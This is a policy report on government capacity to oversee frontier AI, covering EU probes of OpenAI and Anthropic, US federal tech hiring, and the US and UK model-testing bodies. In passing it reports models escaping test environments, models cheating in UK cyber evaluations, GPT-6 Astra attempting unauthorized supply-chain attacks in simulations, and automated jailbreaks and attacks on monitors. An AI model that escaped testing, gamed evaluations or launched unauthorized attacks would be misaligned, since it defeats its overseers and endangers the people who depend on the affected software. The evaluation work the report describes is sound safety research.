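The Commission first sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's (2026) August 26 report, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents,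 which the office found insufficient.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

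Four months from new powers to a possible formal case is not slow for a regulator, and the Commission had to establish the facts first. Asking questions takes fewer engineers than judging the replies, which requires the office to work out whether a test environment was reasonably secure and whether the developer should have foreseen the escape. These investigations will therefore be a better test of the office's technical capacity than the August questionnaires.

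Politics could also affect how strictly the Commission enforces the Act. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, according to The Next Web. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same response, even if the technical case for the fine were strong.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts reject that reading, the EU would have strong powers over models on the market but little control over a dangerous model that escapes before release.

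## Hiring technologists into the US government

Low pay and slow recruitment held back the EU AI Office, and US agencies have similar problems. Their usual hiring process takes about 100 days, so an agency with 60 days to write AI guidance normally can't hire anyone in time to help. Since 2023, the Biden and Trump administrations have each run a hiring drive that bypassed some of the usual rules. Together they hired roughly 750 people, many of them to build software or help agencies use AI. The published totals don't show how many of these people could test a frontier model or write rules for one.

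### From job description to first day

A manager who wants to hire an engineer first needs a classification for the job. The classification consists of an occupational series, which groups similar jobs, and a grade on the General Schedule, the 15-level pay scale for most federal office workers. Series 2210, for information technology, covers both software engineers and people who run help desks.

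The agency then advertises the job and decides which applicants are qualified. Traditionally, personnel staff compare résumés with the job description and often rely on applicants' ratings of their own skills. Few of these staff are engineers, so they may not be able to tell someone who has used an AI model from someone who has designed tests for one. Agencies can instead have technical experts test or interview the applicants.

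The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) uses both methods. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026), a June memo by OPM director Kupor, describes several pools of candidates. Junior IT specialists took a general assessment and had their résumés reviewed. Software engineers applying to Tech Force, the Trump administration's recruitment program, also completed an outside technical assessment and a technical interview.

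Under the default rules, the agency rates and ranks qualified applicants and gives preference to military veterans. The person it chooses goes through a background check and, for classified work, needs a security clearance. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, puts the default hiring process at about 100 days and a typical clearance at two to six months or more. A tester chosen for the NSA's classified benchmark on the first day of a 60-day deadline could therefore still be waiting for a clearance when the deadline passed.

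Agencies can let people start work sooner by granting interim security clearances before the final decision. They have sometimes cleared political appointees within days, so the long waits are partly due to agencies' priorities.

### Pay and the ways around the rules

The highest General Schedule salary was $195,200 in 2025, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Awards and bonuses could raise total pay to $250,600. Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. People who join the government may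 also have to sell shares in technology companies.

Agencies have several ways around the usual rules, most of which Mahmood describes.

| Route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Skipping the rating and ranking of applicants | Normal pay limits apply |
| Excepted service, such as "Schedule A" jobs | Simpler procedures and recruitment of specific people | Normal pay limits usually apply |
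| Term appointment | Hiring for a fixed period | The agency may lose the person's knowledge afterward |
| Intergovernmental exchange | Borrowing staff from universities, nonprofits and research centers, with shared costs | Does not cover company employees |
| Public-private exchange | Borrowing company employees for a fixed period | Defense Department only; conflicts of interest |
| Highly qualified experts | Hiring and paying outside the normal rules | Defense Department only; limited numbers |

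Most of these measures make hiring faster but don't close the pay gap. Mahmood argues that direct hire helps an agency select people, but that attracting suitable candidates is harder. OPM can approve pay above the usual ceiling for critical positions, so agencies could offer some AI specialists more under existing law.

### Digital teams and a law on AI jobs

The Obama administration set up two technology teams in 2014. The US Digital Service, based in the White House, sent experienced engineers to agencies for short periods to fix important public services. 18F, part of the General Services Administration, was an in-house consultancy that helped agencies build and buy software. In 2021 the Biden administration added the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers. These teams gave agencies engineers who could judge a contractor's work, but their main job was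 improving government services, not overseeing AI companies.

Congress tried to plan for AI staff more directly in the AI in Government Act of 2020. The law required OPM to create or update an AI job category, list the skills that AI jobs need, estimate how many federal employees had such jobs at each agency, and forecast the numbers two and five years ahead. OPM delivered the skills list in July 2023, just over a year late, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The estimate and forecasts were still overdue in February 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024).

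OPM also resisted creating a single job category for AI, saying it would not suit agencies' different needs, and planned a guide to classifying AI work instead. The objection is reasonable, since a statistician, a lawyer and a security engineer may all work on AI, but it did not excuse the missing estimates, which agencies needed to plan their hiring. Stanford Law School quotes Daniel Ho, one of the researchers who audited the early AI mandates, warning that without a forecast and a job category, the government's talent surge could become a "talent blip".

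The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Defense Department also could not say whom to count as an AI worker or which positions required AI skills, FEDweek reported. Without that information, the department will struggle to tell how many more AI experts it needs.

### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

Biden's October 2023 order began what the White House called a National AI Talent Surge. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) describes the surge's first five months. AI job applications to the government's technology programs rose by an average of 288 percent in the month after the order. The US Digital Service alone attracted 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with relevant AI expertise.

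By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people for AI work. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, a program for senior technologists, had added 21, and the US Digital Service had added one. The total passed 200 by July, according to Government Executive (2024), and 250 by October, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The October total was more than double the White House's early target of 100.

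These totals imply that hiring slowed from about 34 people a month in the first five months to about 11 a month in the next seven. Agencies other than the Defense Department had planned to add over 500 more by September 2025, which would have required a much faster pace. They also told the task force that they required over 350 more people to meet current needs.

The Office of Personnel Management had made hiring easier by extending direct hire to several technical job categories and letting agencies hire temporary AI staff for up to four years. But only about 30 percent of AI job announcements after the order used direct hire. The Department of Homeland Security used it for its AI Corps, which had hired over 30 of a planned 50 people by October 2024. They were to work in areas such as air travel, border security and combating child sexual exploitation.

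The surge's total covers "AI and AI-enabling roles", which include data scientists and software engineers but also lawyers, economists, program managers and recruiters. Agencies need many of these people, and a lawyer who understands AI may be more useful for drafting a rule than another programmer. But the total doesn't show how many hires worked on regulation, which was only one of the surge's three priorities, along with using AI in government and supporting research.

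The Defense Department's plans are even harder to interpret. The department told the task force that it would hire over 2,500 people for AI and AI-enabling roles by fiscal year 2024 and over 9,000 by 2025, but GAO had found that the department lacked a clear definition of an AI worker.

### The cuts of 2025

The Trump administration began shrinking the federal workforce in January 2025. Nearly 378,000 people resigned, retired, were laid off or otherwise left 22 major agencies that year, according to GAO. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reported that over 19,500 of them were technology, data and telecommunications workers. The six agencies that had lost the most were advertising for technologists again by February 2026.

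The administration also reorganized the teams that brought in outside engineers. Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it central to his cost-cutting effort. The General Services Administration closed 18F in March 2025, so agencies that had relied on it lost a source of engineers who could check what software contractors were selling them.

GAO's audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows how such losses affect work on AI. The tax agency lost about 40 percent of its IT staff in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported further findings from the audit:

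- The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who focused on AI.
- The office that handles contracts for AI tools lost 40 percent of its staff.
- The chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half of the team left.

GAO concluded that the cuts had significantly affected the IRS's ability to use and oversee its AI. The same people often do both jobs, since someone who builds a model to select tax returns for audit also knows how to check it for errors. GAO's findings about this one agency do not show how much expertise in frontier models the government lost.

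OPM, the agency responsible for rebuilding the workforce, lost staff too. About 41 percent of its employees under 30 left in the period that GAO studied, according to MeriTalk. Of all the employees who left, 57 percent had at least 11 years of federal service, so OPM also lost people who knew the hiring rules well. GAO found that OPM had still not carried out a 2023 recommendation to write a plan for closing its own skills gaps.

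### Tech Force

On December 15, 2025, OPM announced Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for one- or two-year terms. Pay ranges from about $150,000 to $200,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump is recruiting tech personnel for government Tech Force* (2025). About 30 companies support the program, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. They can offer training, consider participants for jobs afterward, and nominate their own employees to serve.

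OPM finds and assesses the candidates, while agencies make the final choices and pay the salaries. One large recruitment campaign saves each agency from running its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* describes this approach as very promising. The main risk is that agencies won't hire the candidates OPM selects, as often happened with the Presidential Management Fellows program. OPM chose the finalists, and agencies then decided whether to hire them. LawAI reports that, on average, half of the finalists did not get a federal job in the ten years before the program ended in 2025. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some candidates probably gave up waiting.

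The table covers Tech Force's first year, using figures from Mahmood, Kupor's memo and FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | More than 35,000 expressions of interest |
| April | OPM began offering candidates to agencies |
| May | About 200 people hired, of whom 10 had started work |
| June | 911 qualified candidates in the pool; about 60 people at work |
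| September | Planned date for a full cohort of 1,000 |
| November 17 | About 500 people at work |

Tech Force attracted plenty of interest but was slow to get people into jobs. In May, 95 percent of those hired had not started. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained in June that onboarding took a long time even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. In August, Pete Waterman, who runs the FedRAMP cloud-approval program, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on administrative leave after the post. Agencies also had to pay the salaries from their existing budgets.

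Tech Force was still growing, from about 60 people in June to 500 in November, and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal. In under a year, it had brought in about twice as many people as Biden's hiring drive had, though the two programs counted different kinds of jobs. Even 1,000 hires would equal only about 5 percent of the technology, data and telecommunications workers who left in 2025, though agencies may have replaced some of the others who left through ordinary hiring.

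Trump's June 2026 order on AI security gave OPM until August 1 to expand Tech Force's hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists. OPM had already opened applications for that role in April. The order set no number of hires and did not define "expand", so placing specialists at one more agency might have been enough to comply.

OPM took two related steps that summer, but it is unconfirmed whether either was meant to meet the deadline. By June 30, the Defense Department had started its own recruitment effort within Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). It sought hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). On August 3, two days after the deadline, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans (Newhouse,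 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). A separate order on workforce planning required those plans. OPM's guidance asked agencies to reserve positions and money for technology hires, including cybersecurity specialists (FedManager, *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance*). Kupor's November total did not show how many of the 500 were cybersecurity specialists.

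### Who can test a model

Most Tech Force jobs involve improving the government's own systems. LawAI notes that the program's listed projects include putting AI into use, building applications, updating data systems and delivering digital services, but not evaluating or monitoring AI models. The June pool contained 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. If agencies hired from these groups in proportion to their size, about 235 of the 500 people at work in November would be software engineers. That is a generous upper limit on how many could soon learn to test frontier models, and most of them would already have other assignments.

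Cybersecurity specialists have more relevant skills. But an advertisement for the Tech Force role on USAJOBS, the government's job site, lists planning and setting up security controls as an example of the work. This is work on defending government networks, and a specialist would need further training to design and interpret hacking tests of AI models.

Writing rules requires different knowledge, because staff must understand what developers can measure, what compliance would cost and which requirements courts would uphold. The Justice Department's legal advice on Tech Force describes the program's members as working on technology projects and "not in policymaking positions", so the program would add few people to rule-writing unless OPM changed its design.

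The second group is therefore probably small. Its clearest members are the staff of the US testing center in the Commerce Department. Intelligence agencies and national laboratories employ others with the right skills, but the hiring programs' figures don't cover them. LawAI suggests adding model evaluation to Tech Force's list of projects, partly because national security work that is hard to find elsewhere might attract stronger candidates. OPM could do this without a new law, and even 20 suitable people would help a testing team more than they would help a department with thousands of engineers.

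Agencies still need to hire people who can use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that a few large agencies accounted for much of the government's AI use, and that staff shortages were one obstacle at others. These hires can also help an agency notice when an AI product does not work as its seller claims. But an agency could meet an ambitious hiring target and still have nobody who could evaluate a frontier model.

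### Keeping people after their terms

Short terms attract people who do not want a government career, and they bring in recent knowledge of a fast-changing field. But when a tester leaves after two years, the government loses their experience with earlier models and with how developers respond to bad results. There is little evidence on how many technologists stay, because the programs mostly report how many people they hired.

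The US Digital Corps is a fellowship designed to lead to a permanent federal job. It graduated its largest class yet in July 2026 (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), so it kept many of its fellows through the cuts, but it is unclear how long they will stay in government. Tech Force's first members have not finished their terms. LawAI recommends letting them apply for permanent jobs without competing against the public for up to three years after their terms end, so that they could also return after a period in industry.

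### Company employees on leave

Tech Force also plans to recruit more than 100 managers from its partner companies. These managers can take unpaid leave while formally remaining company employees. This creates a legal problem because federal law bars outside pay for government work, and technology companies pay employees partly in stock that vests over time.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated March 3, found that members could generally keep receiving stock awarded before they joined because it rewarded earlier work for the company. The opinion assumed that members would stay out of any matter affecting their company, and that the company would confirm it was not paying for their government service. It also assumed that the company was large and had many customers, and did not consider complications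 that might arise with startups.

Without such an arrangement, managers would lose stock as well as take a pay cut, and few might join the government. Critics think the risk of conflicts of interest outweighs this benefit. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, who said advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own workforce with people who might still be beholden to another employer.

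Staying out of a company's affairs is practical for someone improving a benefits website but much harder for someone overseeing frontier AI. A manager on leave from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models, and testing Anthropic's would also be awkward because a bad result could help OpenAI. A rule for all frontier developers would affect every company that sends employees to work in government. These employees could still teach government staff how to run tests, as long as others made the decisions.

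The Tech Force Reserve that Mahmood proposes would make these conflicts more common. Members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies, starting with a $100 million program at the Defense Department. The reserve could provide scarce skills in an emergency, but its members would regularly switch between a job with access to a regulator's confidential information and one with access to their company's. Mahmood's proposal to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules is a better fit for model testing. These experts would be government employees, and 20 would be enough for a small testing team.

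### An outside laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a National AI Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center that would test AI models for security risks, study how to measure them, and advise on export controls. Because its staff would not be civil servants, the laboratory could pay more than an agency, and its researchers could publish their work.

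A small version of the federation's proposed laboratory would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per employee. That figure includes overhead, yet it is less than the top General Schedule salary alone. A laboratory with a similar budget per person could not match AI companies' pay across its whole staff. The federation expects freedom to publish and public service to attract some people anyway, and notes that many senior industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower pay.

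Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. If Commerce had announced one on the day Trump signed the June 2026 order, it would have opened around December 2027, 16 months after the order's last deadline. The Energy Department increased oversight of its centers after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement. Critics have also objected that some centers drift beyond their original purpose, and that agencies renew contracts without openly considering alternatives.

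Ordinary contractors could start sooner than a federally funded center but, unlike a center, they may also want work from the developers whose models they test. Both depend on developers for access to models, and both need capable agency staff to set the questions and check the answers. Federal rules allow an agency to sponsor a center only if the agency has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work.

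## The US and UK bodies that test frontier models

Two public bodies employ people whose main job is to test frontier models: a US center within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both began in 2023 as AI safety institutes. The Commerce Department renamed the US center the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI.

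In April 2024 the two bodies agreed to test models together, share research and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They still work together, but UK AISI now has several times as much money as the US center and publishes far more. The US center also lost two directors in 2026.

### Money and staff

Published comparisons of the US center's budget with UK AISI's seem to conflict. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives the US center's budget as $10 million a year and UK AISI's as about eight times that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times the US center's funding. An older Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, puts the British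 budget at roughly ten times the US one.

The comparisons differ mainly in the US figure. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal year 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. It spread the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so it had about $15 million in 2026. The first two comparisons imply similar UK budgets of $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million). The federation's ratio implies about $100 million. The loan period ended with fiscal year 2026 on September 30, so $10 million is probably the better guide to the center's regular income.

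Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US center. UK AISI had about 250 people in August 2025, so the US center probably has fewer than about 80. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that a technical employee at the top of the General Schedule costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing, though lower-paid staff and people on loan from other agencies would raise the number.

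The center is small, but Transformer describes its technical staff as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models.

| | US testing center | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $100 million |
| Staff | Probably fewer than 80 | About 250 in August 2025 |
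| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Published tests of US models in 2026 | Only as comparisons for Chinese models | Several, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Links to national leaders | Informal reporting to the White House | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister |

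Neither body's total computing power is public. Computing power may matter less than staff numbers, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. The federation cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with 16,000 for training Meta's Llama 3.1.

### How an evaluation works

If a developer has released a model's weights, testers can run it on their own machines without permission. A closed model runs only on the developer's servers, so testers need an agreement with the developer. That agreement determines how early they get access and whether they can use the model without its safeguards.

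In July 2026, the two bodies jointly compared the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with those of US closed models. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran the US models with safeguards disabled. They had less control over Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public. Its hosting setup limited which tests they could run, so they had to estimate its overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. This limited access left a wider margin of error than for the other models.

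Testers then choose the tasks. Some are questions with known answers. Others are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Testers can also use a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must chain many such steps together.

Uplift studies measure how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. They are important for assessing weapons risks because a model may have extensive chemistry knowledge without making a novice more dangerous. The US center released draft guidance on these studies in November. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The public has 90 days to comment.

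Testers must also decide how long the model can work. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI found that raising these limits changed how capable models appeared, which tasks they could solve and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A tester with a small computing budget can therefore underestimate a model.

Safeguard testing measures how easily someone can make a model do what its developer has forbidden. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated method for generating "jailbreaks", inputs that get around safeguards, and the method worked against the best-defended systems. UK AISI has also attacked the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. The strength of safeguards varies greatly between models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026)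 used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

A score alone can mislead, so testers also read records of what the model did. A model may have found an answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was flawed. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Checking for this takes skilled people, because the record of a single evaluation can run to hundreds of pages.

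The two bodies published their Kimi K3 report a week after the model's release and called it preliminary. The US center's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 34 days after that model's release. Both assessments used some existing tests, so the 30-day access period in Trump's June order may be long enough to run a prepared set of tests, though it would rarely be enough to create a good new set.

There is no settled method for testing frontier models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice for an earlier draft from the US center, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

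### The US center's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the US center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the results for nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The center ran the model on rented processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then reproduced the score DeepSeek had published for one test, which made it unlikely that a setup error had hurt the model's performance. The center had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which a Chinese model did badly.

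Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, which made it hard for developers to train their models on the questions. One was PortBench, the center's own test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The table shows five of the nine.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
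| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the first two benchmarks but trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on the other three. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with US models released about two months earlier, but the center found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Familiarity with public tests could explain part of the difference. DeepSeek may also have reported the tests that suited its model.

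To combine the benchmarks, the center used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The center then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

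The eight-month estimate is less precise than it seems. The center gave each of the five areas equal weight, including mathematics, where every model scored at least 90 percent and the tests barely distinguished between them. It also estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from only a sample of the challenges. UK AISI later tested only hacking and found a smaller gap, with DeepSeek V4 and another open-weight model performing like closed models released four to seven months before them.

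The study is a sound comparison of capabilities, but it covers only a small part of a safety evaluation. It did not test whether DeepSeek V4 would help someone make a weapon or how well its safeguards worked. It found that the model cost less to run than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, which could help it spread.

### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited its release because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that UK AISI received early access. The institute had been running the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models.

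UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two sets of tests. One used expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time, with five attempts at each challenge and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

The harder test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company's network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.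 It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack the equipment itself.

UK AISI cautioned that the simulated company had no defenders or security software, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but the tests could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

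Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that could finish the range 45 percent of the time would finish it three or fewer times in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more times in another quarter. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. That increase could have been luck, but the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), which is better evidence that the model had improved.

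When the models were retested a month after the first report, the earlier figures were already out of date. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", the best of them in seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 had finished it once. UK AISI now plans ranges with active defenders, because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It has also had trouble estimating the pace of change. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend too.

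### Whose findings developers cite

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered. Neither card listed any that the US center had discovered, although both companies are American.

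Companies choose what to put in their system cards, so they may have left out findings from the US center, and two cards are a small sample. But these citations are better evidence of useful work than a general acknowledgment would be, because a company can act on a specific vulnerability before release. UK AISI also has agreements with several developers. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026.

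UK AISI also has more influence within its own government, even though it has no regulatory powers. Regulators draw on its findings, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organizations on defending their networks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

### The June export controls

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to suspend both. The US center, which is part of the same department, appears to have tested Anthropic's technology days before it went offline. Chris Fall, who then led the center, reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do.

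According to Transformer, the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. It describes a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, appears to have had less influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House first responded, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The center also played a marginal role when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

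The Commerce Department had the legal power to stop a model and a team that could test one, but nothing required officials to wait for the team's results before using that power, and a larger budget would not have changed that. The account of this decision comes largely from one outlet's reporting on private discussions, and officials may have relied on intelligence or on Anthropic's own tests. Even then, the government made one of its most important decisions about a frontier model without giving much weight to its own evaluation.

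The rest of the government was not well prepared either. IFP notes that the agency that helps protect critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

### Directors, agreements and the halt to publication

The US center's difficulties had started in April, when the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Other staff have left, though the number is not public.

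In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, so outsiders could no longer read what the companies had agreed to. Transformer's sources said the center was still testing frontier models, so the agreements may still be in effect.

In June the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials on June 26. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing under that month's executive order, but argued that published findings help other researchers and show businesses which Chinese models to avoid. Members of Congress began asking in August about the halt, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

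The halt was only partial. NIST lists assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that the center published between June and September. In October, the center also joined the NSA and other agencies in issuing advice on preparing for AI incidents, according to an NSA press release (2026).

The list also suggests that the shortage of reports on US models began long before June. All the model evaluations listed from 2025 and 2026 are of Chinese systems. The last evaluations of a particular US model date from late 2024, when the center worked with UK AISI. The center may have tested many US models since then and reported the results privately. Private reports could help a developer fix a problem, but the public and most of Congress would not know what the problem was.

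UK AISI posted about 40 updates between February and October 2026. In one from September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. By November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated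 Press. The center remained part of the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings inconvenient to the technology industry. The center's conclusions could affect decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Congress and the public need to know that the results are honest. An informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect because there is no written rule on who can change a report. The halt to publication gives the critics some support, since it showed the administration was willing to control what the center released.

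Others think the change could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown why the center's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The June export controls support that argument, because the center was independent enough to run its own tests but the people deciding what to do about Mythos paid little attention to those tests.

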